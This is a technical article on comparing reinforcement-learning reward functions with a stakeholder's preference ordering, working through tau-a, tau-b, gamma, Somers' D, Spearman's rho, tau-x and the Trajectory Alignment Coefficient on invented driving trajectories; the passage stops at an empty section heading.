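# Choosing a rank agreement statistic to check a reward function against stakeholder orderings

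## What is compared: two orderings of the same behaviours

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number for each step it takes. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high total. People write this rule or fit it to data, and a rule that looks sensible can still give its highest total to behaviour nobody wanted. One way to check for this in advance is to ask a person to rank some example behaviours by preference, work out how the reward function ranks them, and compare the two orders. A rank agreement statistic turns the comparison into a single number. Several such statistics exist, and they differ in how heavily they count different mistakes, so the choice of statistic can decide which of two candidate reward functions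 looks better.

Each example behaviour is a trajectory, which is a complete record of an agent's behaviour from a starting state to the end. The stakeholder is the person whose preferences count. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists many stakeholders for a self-driving car, including passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents. The comparison needs only one stakeholder.

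### Why check before training

The usual way to judge a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. They object that it often takes a lot of computation, and that it can make a good reward function look bad when the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, or a bad one look good. Suppose a user ranks three places an agent can reach, and the reward function ranks the same place first but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the user's favourite and passes the test. If that place becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent will go to the place the user likes least.

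Practitioners rely on the rollout method anyway. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. In a second study, 30 experts were asked to pick a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a small grid game. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote rewards whose best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) was not the intended one. When the researchers ranked thousands of rewards by how well the trained agents did, the rankings were largely uncorrelated from one training set-up to another, so a result from training depends partly on the algorithm.

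In some domains, training runs are a problem because trying out half-trained policies in the real world would be costly or unsafe. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) studies three such domains: pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and highway driving. Scoring recorded trajectories with a candidate reward takes only arithmetic. The trajectories still have to be collected, for example from human demonstrations or partly trained agents, but one collection can be used for any number of candidate rewards.

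The person's ordering is also fairly easy to obtain. People find it hard to give behaviours consistent numerical scores, as Knox and colleagues observe, but they can sometimes easily say which of two is better.

### How a reward function orders behaviours

A reward function scores steps, and the stakeholder judges whole trajectories. The link between them is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

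G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. Of two trajectories with the same start, the one with the higher return ranks higher. The comparison also tests the discount factor, because changing it can change the order. Ten points received after twenty steps are worth about 8.2 at γ = 0.99 and about 1.2 at γ = 0.9. A trajectory that earns three points immediately therefore ranks below one that earns the delayed ten at γ = 0.99, but above it at γ = 0.9.

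Judging a reward function only step by step is risky. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically weigh how good each single action looks, while the algorithm optimises the sum of rewards. Knox gives an example in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. An agent should reach a goal quickly, and the designer gives it one point for every move towards the goal and nothing otherwise. Each step gets a reasonable score, but an agent that keeps stepping back and forth collects more points than one that arrives. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns rewards from preferences, notes that a learned reward can correlate well with the true one state by state and still put whole behaviours in the wrong order.

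When outcomes depend on chance, the stakeholder and the reward function order probability distributions over trajectories, and the reward function does so by expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car with three possible outcomes: a successful drive has return 10, staying parked has return 0, and a crash has return −50. The paper adds a gamble that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore gives the order success, gamble, parked, crash. A person would probably rather leave the car parked than accept one crash in ten drives, which gives the order success, parked, gamble, crash.

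The three plain trajectories could not expose this fault, because the person's ordering of them matches the reward's. Changing the crash from −50 to −100 would leave those three in the same order but lower the gamble to −1, below the parked car. An ordering of single trajectories therefore does not show how much risk a reward function tolerates. The original reward ranks driving above parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

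Published reward functions have failed much easier comparisons. Knox and colleagues took nine from research on autonomous driving and computed the return of a drive that crashes halfway and of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. In the slides' example, the reward is one point for each stretch of progress and minus one for a collision, so four stretches followed by a crash total 3, while the parked car gets 0. Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which driving and parking would be equally good under each reward function. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

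### Counting pairs

A mismatch like the parked car's reveals a flaw, but measuring how much of the ordering is wrong requires checking every pair of behaviours. A pair is concordant if the stakeholder and the reward function order it the same way, and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. P is the number of concordant pairs, and Q is the number of discordant pairs. A pair is tied if either side ranks its two behaviours equally. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the stakeholder. Pairs tied by both are excluded from all four counts.

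Four items make six pairs. In the car example, only the pair of gamble and parked car is discordant, so P = 5 and Q = 1.

Muslimani and colleagues built their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) on these counts. They take the pairs that a person has compared, order each pair again by expected return under the reward function and discount factor, and compute Kendall's tau-b between the two sets of preferences. Tau-b divides P − Q by the number of pairs, corrected for ties. It ranges from −1, when every pair is reversed, to 1, when every pair agrees. In this example, it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

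TAC is designed for a common division of labour, in which a domain expert knows what good behaviour looks like and a practitioner has to write the reward. Some earlier checks could show only whether a reward was aligned. TAC measures the degree of alignment, so it can separate two rewards that lead to the same best policy but order the mediocre behaviours differently. This matters when an agent acts in the world while it is still learning, because much of its behaviour will be mediocre. However, TAC doesn't measure how serious an error is. If the reward function had ranked the parked car above the successful drive and otherwise agreed with the person, the score would again have been 0.67, even though the best policy would then be never to drive.

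The stakeholder need not compare every pair of behaviours. A complete order gives a relation for every pair, which may be a tie, while a partial order leaves some pairs without one. Muslimani and colleagues give a case with three items in which the person prefers the first to the third and the second to the third, but has never compared the first with the second. That pair is left out of the count. It is not a tie, which would mean the person had compared the two and found them equally good. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues treat a partial ordering over trajectories as one way to state a task, and prove that reward functions can express many such tasks but not all.

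### Changes to the reward that leave the order alone

Two reward functions can look different and still train the same behaviour. A useful check should give them the same score, and a check based on order does so in two important cases.

Positive rescaling multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number, so the ordering stays the same. It can, however, change the numerical distance between two reward functions. As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*, a reward function and a positive multiple of it can be arbitrarily far apart in ordinary distance while ordering all policies identically, and a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, which orders them in reverse.

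Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to make learning faster. Done carelessly, it changes the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, mentions a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a value, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

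r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever the agent gains by entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a trajectory of T steps all the intermediate terms cancel, and the new return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the trajectory never ends, the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to nothing. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. Trajectories that begin in the same state all shift by the same amount, so their order survives.

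Potential-based shaping may change the order of two behaviours that start in different states. Suppose a drive from a garage has return 10 and a drive from a motorway slip road has return 8. If the potential is 5 at the garage and 0 at the slip road, the shaped returns are 5 and 8, so the order reverses even though the driving is the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for tasks without an end, TAC is unaffected by every potential-based shaping if and only if the two members of each compared pair share a start-state distribution. The "only if" half works like the garage example, because when the distributions differ, putting enough potential on the states that are likelier under one of them can always reverse the pair. A particular potential may still be harmless if it has the same value at every possible start state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in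 Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a potential k-initial.

The potential at the end of a trajectory can also affect the ordering. When a task has a natural end, the potential must be zero in the terminal states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step exists to subtract the last potential. A recording cut off partway has the same problem, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that its shaped return depends on the state in which it stops. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the start state when they sampled trajectories for their user study, to keep the invariance, but their episodes stopped after 200 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 13% of the final potential would still be in the return of a shaped reward,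 a small share but enough to reverse the order of two trajectories with close returns.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is as harmless as rescaling in tasks without an end, but in tasks that end, a positive constant favours longer trajectories. Suppose that, without discounting, a punctual drive takes 30 steps for a return of 10 and a late one takes 50 steps for a return of 8. A bonus of 0.2 per step raises these returns to 16 and 18, which puts the late drive first. According to Knox's slides, all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length for the constant to be harmless. Typical driving tasks do not meet this condition. In those tasks, a change in the score is correct because the constant has changed what the agent would learn.

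An order-based check can be stricter than training requires. Suppose pulling out into traffic leads with equal probability to a clear road or to hard braking. One reward function gives 10 for the clear road and 0 for the braking, and another gives 5 for either. Every policy has the same expected return under both, so training does not require a check to distinguish them. But two recorded drives that differ only in which outcome occurred have different returns under the first function and tie under the second. Comparing the distributions of drives that policies produce, instead of individual drives, removes the discrepancy.

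### Distances that need the true reward

Another family of methods measures the distance from a candidate reward to a known correct one. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping, and then correlates their values over a broad sample of single steps. A small distance limits the policy regret, meaning the true value an agent loses by training on the candidate instead of the correct reward. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible steps, such as a household robot teleporting across a room, where a learned reward is likely to be arbitrary. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment to stay near steps that can happen. STARC, from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, also treats rewards as equal when they differ only by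 luck, as in the traffic example, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. These guarantees are stronger than any rank statistic on a few trajectories can offer, but the methods all require the correct reward function, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely available outside benchmarks. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, chose TAC for that reason, although it has no such guarantee. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used TAC to filter rewards for a racing game, describes the link between a high score and a well-liked agent as an unproven intuition. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also warn that a reward can be accurate on a test set and wrong on the behaviour that training later produces.

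### Six drives

A small invented example lets us compare the statistics on the same data. Six complete trajectories start with the same car in the same parking space. In A the car arrives on time, in B it arrives late, in C it stays parked, in D it sets out and turns back, in E it scrapes a wall, and in F it crashes. The stakeholder ranks them in that order, from best to worst, with no ties or missing comparisons, so Y₀ is zero throughout. The six trajectories make 15 pairs.

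| Reward function | Order by return | P | Q | X₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | B > A > C > D > E > F | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | A > B > C > D > F > E | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 3 | A = B > C = D = E = F | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Reward 4 | F > A > B > C > D > E | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Reward 5 | A > E > D > B > C > F | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Rewards 1 and 2 each swap one pair of adjacent behaviours. Reward 1 puts the late arrival above the punctual one, and Reward 2 puts the crash above the scraped wall. Reward 3 gives points only for arriving. It reverses no pairs, but it ties seven, including the parked car and the crash.

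Rewards 4 and 5 have the same counts but very different faults. Reward 4 puts five of the six drives in the correct order but ranks the crash first, so an agent choosing the highest return among these six would crash. Under Reward 5, the same agent would arrive on time, although the scraped wall ranks second and the late arrival only fourth. Any statistic that uses only P, Q and the ties gives both rewards the same score.

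## Tau-a, tau-b and their relatives: what each divides by

Coefficients that count pairs all start from the difference P − Q, which is hard to interpret on its own because its range grows with the number of items. Rider (1952), in *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, a technical report for the US Air Force, points out that a difference of 6 means perfect agreement on four objects but might mean very poor agreement on a larger number. On the six drives, a perfect reward function would reach 15. Dividing P − Q by a count of pairs puts every comparison on one scale, from −1 to 1. The coefficients differ only in which pairs the divisor counts, and they are all equal when there are no ties.

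### When nothing is tied

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, introduced the coefficient now known as Kendall's tau, and recommended it as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. Without ties it is

τ = (P − Q) / N,

where N is the number of pairs under comparison. A complete ordering of n items gives N = n(n − 1)/2. Rewards 1 and 2 both score (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87, and Rewards 4 and 5 both score (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33.

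Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward function orders correctly, P/N. Without ties, every pair that is not concordant is discordant, so Q = N − P and

τ = 2 × accuracy − 1.

Reward 1 has an accuracy of 93% and a tau of 0.87. Reward 4 has an accuracy of 67% and a tau of 0.33, so 0.33 does not mean "one third right". Ranking at random achieves an accuracy of 50% on average, which corresponds to a tau of zero.

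Vigna (2014) explains in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* that tau depends on how many swaps of neighbouring items it takes to turn one list into the other. That number is Q. Reward 1 needs one swap. Reward 4 needs five, because the crash must move from first place to last, one place at a time. Reward 5 also needs five, spread over four drives in the middle of the list. Rewards 4 and 5 have the same tau because they need the same number of swaps.

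### Spearman's rho

The other well-known rank correlation, Spearman's rho, is the ordinary linear correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's rank on the stakeholder's list and its rank on the reward function's list. Under Reward 4 the crash is five places out and each of the other drives is one place out, so Σd² = 25 + 5 = 30 and ρ = 0.14. Under Reward 5 the displacements are 0, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 0, so Σd² = 18 and ρ = 0.49.

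Rho therefore separates the two rewards that tau scores equally, and it gives the higher score to the one that ranks the punctual arrival first. The difference comes from the length of the jump, not from which drive is at the top of the list. A reward function that drops the punctual arrival from first place to last and keeps the other five drives in order also has a rho of 0.14, although an agent choosing among the six drives would only arrive late instead of crashing.

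Without ties, the Σd² in rho's formula is twice a sum over the discordant pairs, in which each pair counts for the number of places between its two members on the stakeholder's list. Reversing the punctual arrival and the crash therefore counts five times as much as reversing the punctual arrival and the late one. This weighting is hard to justify, because places don't measure how much worse one drive is than another. In Rider's example, the heights of four men differ by two inches, one inch and four inches from one man to the next, while their ranks differ by one each time. The number of places also depends on which trajectories happen to be in the sample. Adding ten more late arrivals between A and B would make the same reversal count for eleven places instead of one.

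Rho also needs a rank for every item, which a person who has compared only some of the pairs has not supplied. Pair counts need only the comparisons. Tau, unlike rho, also converts directly to the share of comparisons that come out right. For one pair of five-item rankings, Rider gets a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4, so a threshold chosen for one coefficient doesn't carry over to the other. Rider generally prefers tau, which seems the right choice for checking a reward function against someone's comparisons.

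### Five divisors

When there are ties, the single coefficient is replaced by several. *The Treatment of Ties in Ranking Problems* (Kendall, 1945) compares two older ways of handling ties, one from Student (the pen name of W. S. Gosset) and one from Woodbury, and sets out the conditions under which each is better. Woodbury's treatment leads to tau-a and Student's to tau-b. Leo Goodman and William Kruskal later proposed gamma, and Robert Somers proposed D, which can be calculated in two directions. All of these coefficients use P − Q as the numerator, to which tied pairs add nothing, but they differ in whether tied pairs count in the denominator.

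| Coefficient | Divisor | Pairs in the divisor | Reward 3 | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | N | every pair, tied or not | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0/15 = 0 |
| Tau-b | √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)) | geometric mean of the pairs the stakeholder orders and the pairs the reward orders | 8/√(15 × 8) = 0.73 | 0/0 |
| Gamma | P + Q | pairs that both sides order | 8/8 = 1 | 0/0 |
| Somers' D, given the stakeholder's order | P + Q + X₀ | pairs the stakeholder orders | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0/15 = 0 |
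| Somers' D, given the reward's order | P + Q + Y₀ | pairs the reward orders | 8/8 = 1 | 0/0 |

Reward 3, which gives points only for arriving and ties seven pairs, scores from 0.53 to 1, depending on the divisor. The other four rewards have no ties, so each gets the same score from all five coefficients.

Most of these statistics are easiest to interpret as a difference between two probabilities for a random pair. Newson (2006), in *On the central role of Somers' D*, defines tau-a as the probability that a randomly drawn pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant. Somers' D is the same difference among pairs that one chosen side has ordered, and gamma is the same difference among pairs that both sides have ordered. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions of Somers' D, with their common sign, and has no such interpretation. For Reward 3, it is the square root of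 0.53 × 1.

The two directions of Somers' D are easy to confuse in software, which usually labels one variable independent and the other dependent. According to the manual for the statistics package SAS, Somers' D corrects only for pairs tied on the independent variable. It leaves those pairs out of the divisor. The stakeholder's ordering must therefore be the independent variable when the goal is to measure how much of it the reward function reproduces. Swapping the two variables raises Reward 3's score from 0.53 to a perfect 1.

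A published "Kendall's tau" on data with ties could be either tau-a or tau-b. Rider and Vigna both give the tau-b formula and call it simply Kendall's tau. In Rider's worked example, two people rank six objects, and one ties four of the 15 pairs while the other ties one. Tau-b is 10/√(11 × 14), or 0.81, while tau-a would be 10/15, or 0.67.

Woodbury noticed that tau-a equals the average of the ordinary tau over every way of breaking the ties. Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, check this on a list of six items with three of them tied. The three tied items can be ordered in six ways, giving taus from 0.2 to 0.6 with an average of 0.4, which equals tau-a. Reward 3 has a tie between two drives and another among four, which makes 2 × 24 = 48 possible orders. Tau would be 1 if every tie were broken to agree with the stakeholder's ordering and 1/15, or 0.07,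 if every tie were broken against it, and the average over all 48 orders is 0.53.

Tau-a still equals twice the accuracy minus one if a tied pair counts as half correct. Reward 3 then has an accuracy of 11.5/15, or 77%, which again gives 0.53. Its accuracy is 53% if ties count as wrong and 100% if they are left out. An accuracy figure for a reward function with ties therefore means little without the rule used to count them.

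### How much should a tie cost?

When a reward agrees with the stakeholder ordering on all 15 pairs, tau-a, tau-b and gamma all equal 1. Reversing one pair lowers all three to 0.87. Tying that pair instead lowers tau-a to 0.93 and tau-b to 0.97, and leaves gamma at 1. A tie therefore lowers tau-a half as much as a reversal does, and tau-b roughly a quarter as much. Reward 3 has seven ties. Its tau-a falls between that of a reward with three reversals and that of a reward with four, and its tau-b is almost the same as that of a reward with two.

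How much a score should penalize undecided pairs depends on what the score is for. If a practitioner wants to know whether to trust the reward function when it ranks one drive above another, 1 is the correct score, because Reward 3 never ranks a pair the wrong way round. But in training, the reward function takes the stakeholder's place. The agent can learn only from the reward function that staying parked is better than crashing, and Reward 3 doesn't supply that information. For this purpose, the seven undecided pairs are missing parts of the specification, and 0.53 is the better score.

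Kendall's own distinction between the two taus supports the same conclusion. As Urbano and Marrero explain it, tau-a is for cases where one ranking is the true one and the other comes from an observer who may fail to tell some items apart. The observer was expected to distinguish them, so the tied pairs stay in the divisor. Tau-b is for cases with two observers and no true ranking, where a tie leaves nothing to compare. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, for example, Hardy and Kim (2026) used tau-b to compare 16 language models' ratings of transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons with human experts' ratings. Both sides used rating scales with few steps, and neither had access to a true order.

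Checking a reward function is closer to the first case, because the stakeholder's ordering is the standard that the reward function is meant to reproduce. On that reasoning, TAC, which uses tau-b, scores reward functions with many ties slightly too high. One argument for tau-b is that people's orderings are not the truth either, since someone made to rank two nearly equal drives may pick one arbitrarily. That is a good reason to let the stakeholder declare ties, but a weaker reason to be lenient about a reward function that scores a parked car and a crash equally, because nobody would call that difference arbitrary.

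Gonzalez and Nelson, in *Measuring ordinal association in situations that contain tied scores*, argue that ties should be excluded when the procedure forces them, for instance when a rater has to place many items on a scale with fewer steps. This rule seems to favour the lenient answer for Reward 3, which cannot avoid ties because it has only two levels for six drives. Even the best two-level reward, which would split the drives three and three, ties six pairs and reaches only 0.60 by tau-a and 0.77 by tau-b. But the rule fits a stakeholder who had to answer on a three-point scale much better than it fits a reward function that rewards only one event. The stakeholder may see differences that the scale has no room for, while a reward function makes no finer distinctions than its levels, and training treats the drives it ties as equal.

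Another weakness of gamma is that a reward function can raise it by tying more pairs. A reward that penalizes only the crash orders five pairs, all correctly, and ties the other ten. Its gamma is 1, yet an agent trained on it could stay parked forever or scrape the wall every day without penalty. Somers' D given the reward's order has the same weakness.

Tau-a has the opposite problem with this reward. Its score is 5/15, or 0.33, the same as Reward 4, which ranks the crash first. The scores match because tau-a treats ten ties as five pairs right and five wrong, which gives exactly Reward 4's counts. But the two rewards would produce very different drivers. Tau-b separates them, with 0.58 for this reward and 0.33 for Reward 4.

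Penalising a tie half as much as a reversal would be exactly right if agents chose at random among equally rewarded behaviours. But learning agents tend to settle on whichever behaviour is easiest to find, and doing nothing is usually very easy. A variant of Reward 3 that also gives its point for staying parked ties A, B and C above D, E and F. This is the best two-level split, so tau-a rises from 0.53 to 0.60 and tau-b from 0.73 to 0.77, even though the variant removes the agent's only reason to leave the parking space.

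No divisor can fix this, because a divisor depends on how many pairs are tied, not on which ones. The practical remedy is to report P, Q and X₀ next to the coefficient, and to look at the tied pairs when X₀ is large. The problem seldom arises with dense rewards, which give feedback at most steps, because two returns are rarely exactly equal. Muslimani and colleagues note that sparse rewards are less common in practice because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals.

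### The constant reward

If a reward function gives every trajectory the same return, all 15 pairs are tied, so P and Q are both zero. Tau-a is 0/15, which is zero, and so is Somers' D given the stakeholder's order. Tau-b is 0/√(15 × 0), which is undefined.

Vigna's restatement of Kendall's 1945 definition shows why. It gives each side a list with one entry per pair: 1 if the side prefers the first item, −1 if it prefers the second, and 0 if it ties them. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives P − Q. Tau-b divides this sum by the product of the lists' geometric lengths, so it is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Each list's length is the square root of the number of pairs that its side orders. A constant reward orders no pairs, so its list has length zero and the angle, and therefore tau-b, is undefined.

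Zero and a missing value are both defensible results for a constant reward. Urbano and Marrero interpret zero as meaning that the observer ranks no better than chance, and a missing value as meaning that there are no pairs on which to measure agreement. Zero is more convenient for filtering candidate rewards, because it places the constant reward below every reward that orders more pairs correctly than incorrectly. A program that computes tau-b needs an explicit rule for this case, because a single missing value can disrupt the sorting of hundreds of candidates.

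One published comparison reports neither value. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, tested several measures on a grid-world task in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The paper reports a TAC of −1, averaged over ten versions of the task, for an uninformative candidate reward that is constant across all steps. Since −1 is the lowest possible score, the TAC must have been −1 in every version.

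If all the returns were equal, the tau-b formula cannot have produced that number, and the code must have used a different rule for ties. One such rule counts every tie as an error, and a small slip in a definition can introduce it. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues call a pair discordant when the sign of the difference in returns does not match the person's label. They describe this as equivalent to the difference having the wrong sign. The two conditions give different results when the returns are equal, because a difference of zero matches neither label. Under the first condition, a constant reward has Q = 15 and scores −1, and Reward 3 has P = 8 and Q = 7 and scores 0.07.

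The returns may not have been equal, though, because a positive constant at every step gives longer trajectories higher returns. In this task the true reward is higher the sooner the agent reaches the goal. The preferred trajectories came from a fully trained agent and the others from a half-trained one, so a positive constant would have ranked the pairs backwards. In the same results, the constant reward scores −0.94 on Wang and colleagues' own measure, which is based on Spearman's rho, and this supports the explanation. Rho is also 0/0 when all the values on one side are tied, so a score that low suggests that the returns differed, unless the code broke ties arbitrarily.

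Changing the sign of the reward would show which explanation is right. A correctly computed tau changes sign when every return does. If trajectory length explains the result, a negative constant reward would score 1, and it would deserve to, because a small penalty per step is a sensible way to encourage an agent to finish quickly. If the code counts ties as errors, both constants would score −1. The same test works on any unfamiliar implementation of these coefficients and takes one extra line of code.

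### Soft-TAC and its limit

TAC cannot serve directly as a target for training a reward function by gradient methods, which make many small adjustments and follow whatever improves the score. The score changes only when two returns meet or cross, so a small adjustment usually leaves it exactly where it was. Muslimani and colleagues therefore proposed Soft-TAC, a smooth version:

Soft-TAC = the average over all labelled pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

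Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, a correctly ordered pair contributes 0.96 if its returns differ by 2, but 0.10 if they differ by 0.1.

As α grows, every correctly ordered pair contributes close to 1 and every reversed pair close to −1. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the limit is (P − Q)/N and conclude that Soft-TAC recovers TAC. Their proof sorts all pairs into concordant and discordant ones and sets N = P + Q, which assumes that no two returns in a pair are equal. When X₀ pairs are tied, each of them contributes tanh(0) = 0 at any value of α but still counts in the average. The limit is then

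(P − Q) / (P + Q + X₀).

The limit of Soft-TAC is tau-a over the labelled pairs. The labels don't allow ties in the stakeholder's ordering, so Y₀ is zero, and TAC on the same data is (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q)). For Reward 3, the limit of Soft-TAC is 0.53 and TAC is 0.73. For a reward that gives every trajectory the same return, the limit is 0 and TAC is undefined.

The main theorem about the method holds despite this gap. Training minimises a loss of 1 − Soft-TAC. The theorem states that, for large α and error-free labels, a reward minimises this loss if and only if it orders every labelled pair as the person does, provided that at least one such reward exists. The proof considers only pairs with a loss of 0 (correct) or 2 (reversed). A tied pair has a loss of 1, which is also above zero, so a reward with ties still misses the minimum. Soft-TAC therefore penalises a tie half as much as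 a reversal, as tau-a does.

A learned reward with finely adjustable weights will seldom produce exact ties, so ties should rarely make TAC and Soft-TAC diverge. At any finite α, the two also differ in how they respond to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves TAC unchanged but affects Soft-TAC as much as raising α tenfold. With α = 1, the pair whose returns differed by 0.1 would then contribute 0.76 instead of 0.10. Two rewards that order all trajectories identically can therefore have different Soft-TAC values, so Soft-TAC is unreliable for comparing reward functions that use different scales, though it is suitable for training a single one.

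## Deciding what counts as a tie

The stakeholder in the six-drive example has a strict preference for every pair, but people often call two behaviours equally good. Suppose the stakeholder says this of the parked car (C) and the car that turns back (D), and a reward function without ties orders the other 14 pairs correctly. Then P = 14, Q = 0 and Y₀ = 1. Gamma is 1, tau-b is 0.97 and tau-a is 0.93, the same as when only the reward function ties a pair. A strict reward function cannot reach 1 on tau-a or tau-b, because it has to put either C or D first. Whether the lower scores are appropriate depends on what the stakeholder meant by "equally good".

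### What "level" can mean

Kendall, quoted by Urbano and Marrero, gave two reasons for a tie: the objects may really be indistinguishable, or the observer may be unable to see how they differ. A coarse rating scale can also force a tie between drives that the person would otherwise have ranked.

If the stakeholder is truly indifferent, the tie is a preference like any other, and a strict reward function contradicts it. This is harmless if the agent only ends up with C instead of D, but not if the reward function puts a large gap between them. Suppose turning back has a return of 8, staying parked 2 and crashing −50. The agent would then accept a crash risk of up to 10% to set out and turn back instead of staying parked, while an indifferent stakeholder would accept none.

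A person who cannot tell which drive is better has expressed no preference to check the reward function against, so it makes sense to leave the pair out, just like pairs that nobody compared. The strict reward function then scores 14/14 on every coefficient.

On a three-point scale, the stakeholder might rate A and B good, C and D neutral, and E and F bad. A reward function that has no ties and orders the other 12 pairs as the stakeholder does gets a tau-a of 12/15, or 0.80, and a tau-b of 0.89. Rewards 1 and 2 get the same scores, because the stakeholder's ratings now tie the one pair that each reverses. The scale hides their errors and lowers the score of a reward function that has none. Leaving out the tied pairs fixes the lowered score, but only a finer scale, or a direct comparison of the drives within each level, would reveal the errors.

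A tie can mean that a stakeholder finds two options equally good or that they can't tell which is better. These cases look identical in the data, so the time to separate them is when stakeholders are asked. Offering "equally good" and "can't tell" as different answers takes almost no extra effort.

### Tau-x: a shared tie as agreement

When the stakeholder does mean "equally good", a reward function that also ties C and D reproduces the whole ordering. Its tau-b is 14/√(14 × 14) = 1, but its tau-a is 0.93, because no reward function can reach a tau-a of 1 when the stakeholder ties any items.

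Emond and Mason proposed tau-x in 2002 as a replacement for tau-b. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, explain that it treats a tie as a positive statement of agreement, where tau-b treats it as indifference and gives it a zero. Each side fills in a table with an entry for every ordered pair of items: 1 if it ranks the first item at least as high as the second, and −1 if it ranks it lower. Every pair appears twice, once in each direction, so a strict preference produces a 1 and a −1, while a tie produces two 1s. Tau-x multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by n(n − 1). A concordant pair adds 2, a discordant pair adds −2, and a pair tied by one side only adds 1 − 1 = 0. A pair tied by both sides adds 2. If Z₀ is the number of pairs tied by both sides,

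τₓ = (P − Q + Z₀) / N.

Tau-x is therefore tau-a plus a credit for shared ties. With the stakeholder tying C and D, the scores are:

| Reward function | P | X₀ | Y₀ | Z₀ | Tau-a | Tau-b | Tau-x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, all else correct | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Ties C and D, all else correct | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
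| Constant reward | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.07 |

Emond and Mason objected to tau-b partly because it is undefined (0/0) for a ranking that ties everything, even when that ranking is compared with itself. Tau-x gives 1 for the same comparison. They also proved that tau-x is equivalent to a distance between rankings that Kemeny and Snell had derived from axioms. In that distance, a reversed pair adds 1 and a pair tied in only one ranking adds ½. If the total over N pairs is d, then τₓ = 1 − 2d/N. Gazeel (2025), in *The Definition of a New Correlation Variant for Rankings With Ties*, also arrived at Kemeny's distance, starting from the idea that tied items share a rank. D'Ambrosio's function *tau_x* computes the coefficient in R.

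When the stakeholder ties many pairs, a reward function can easily earn credit for shared ties. If the stakeholder sorts the six drives into three good ones and three bad ones, six of the 15 pairs are tied. A constant reward function then has a tau-x of 6/15, or 0.40, while one that has no ties and orders the other nine pairs correctly gets 9/15, or 0.60. Tau-x is therefore a good choice when the stakeholder's ties express indifference, but a poor one when they result from a coarse scale.

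### Breaking ties at random

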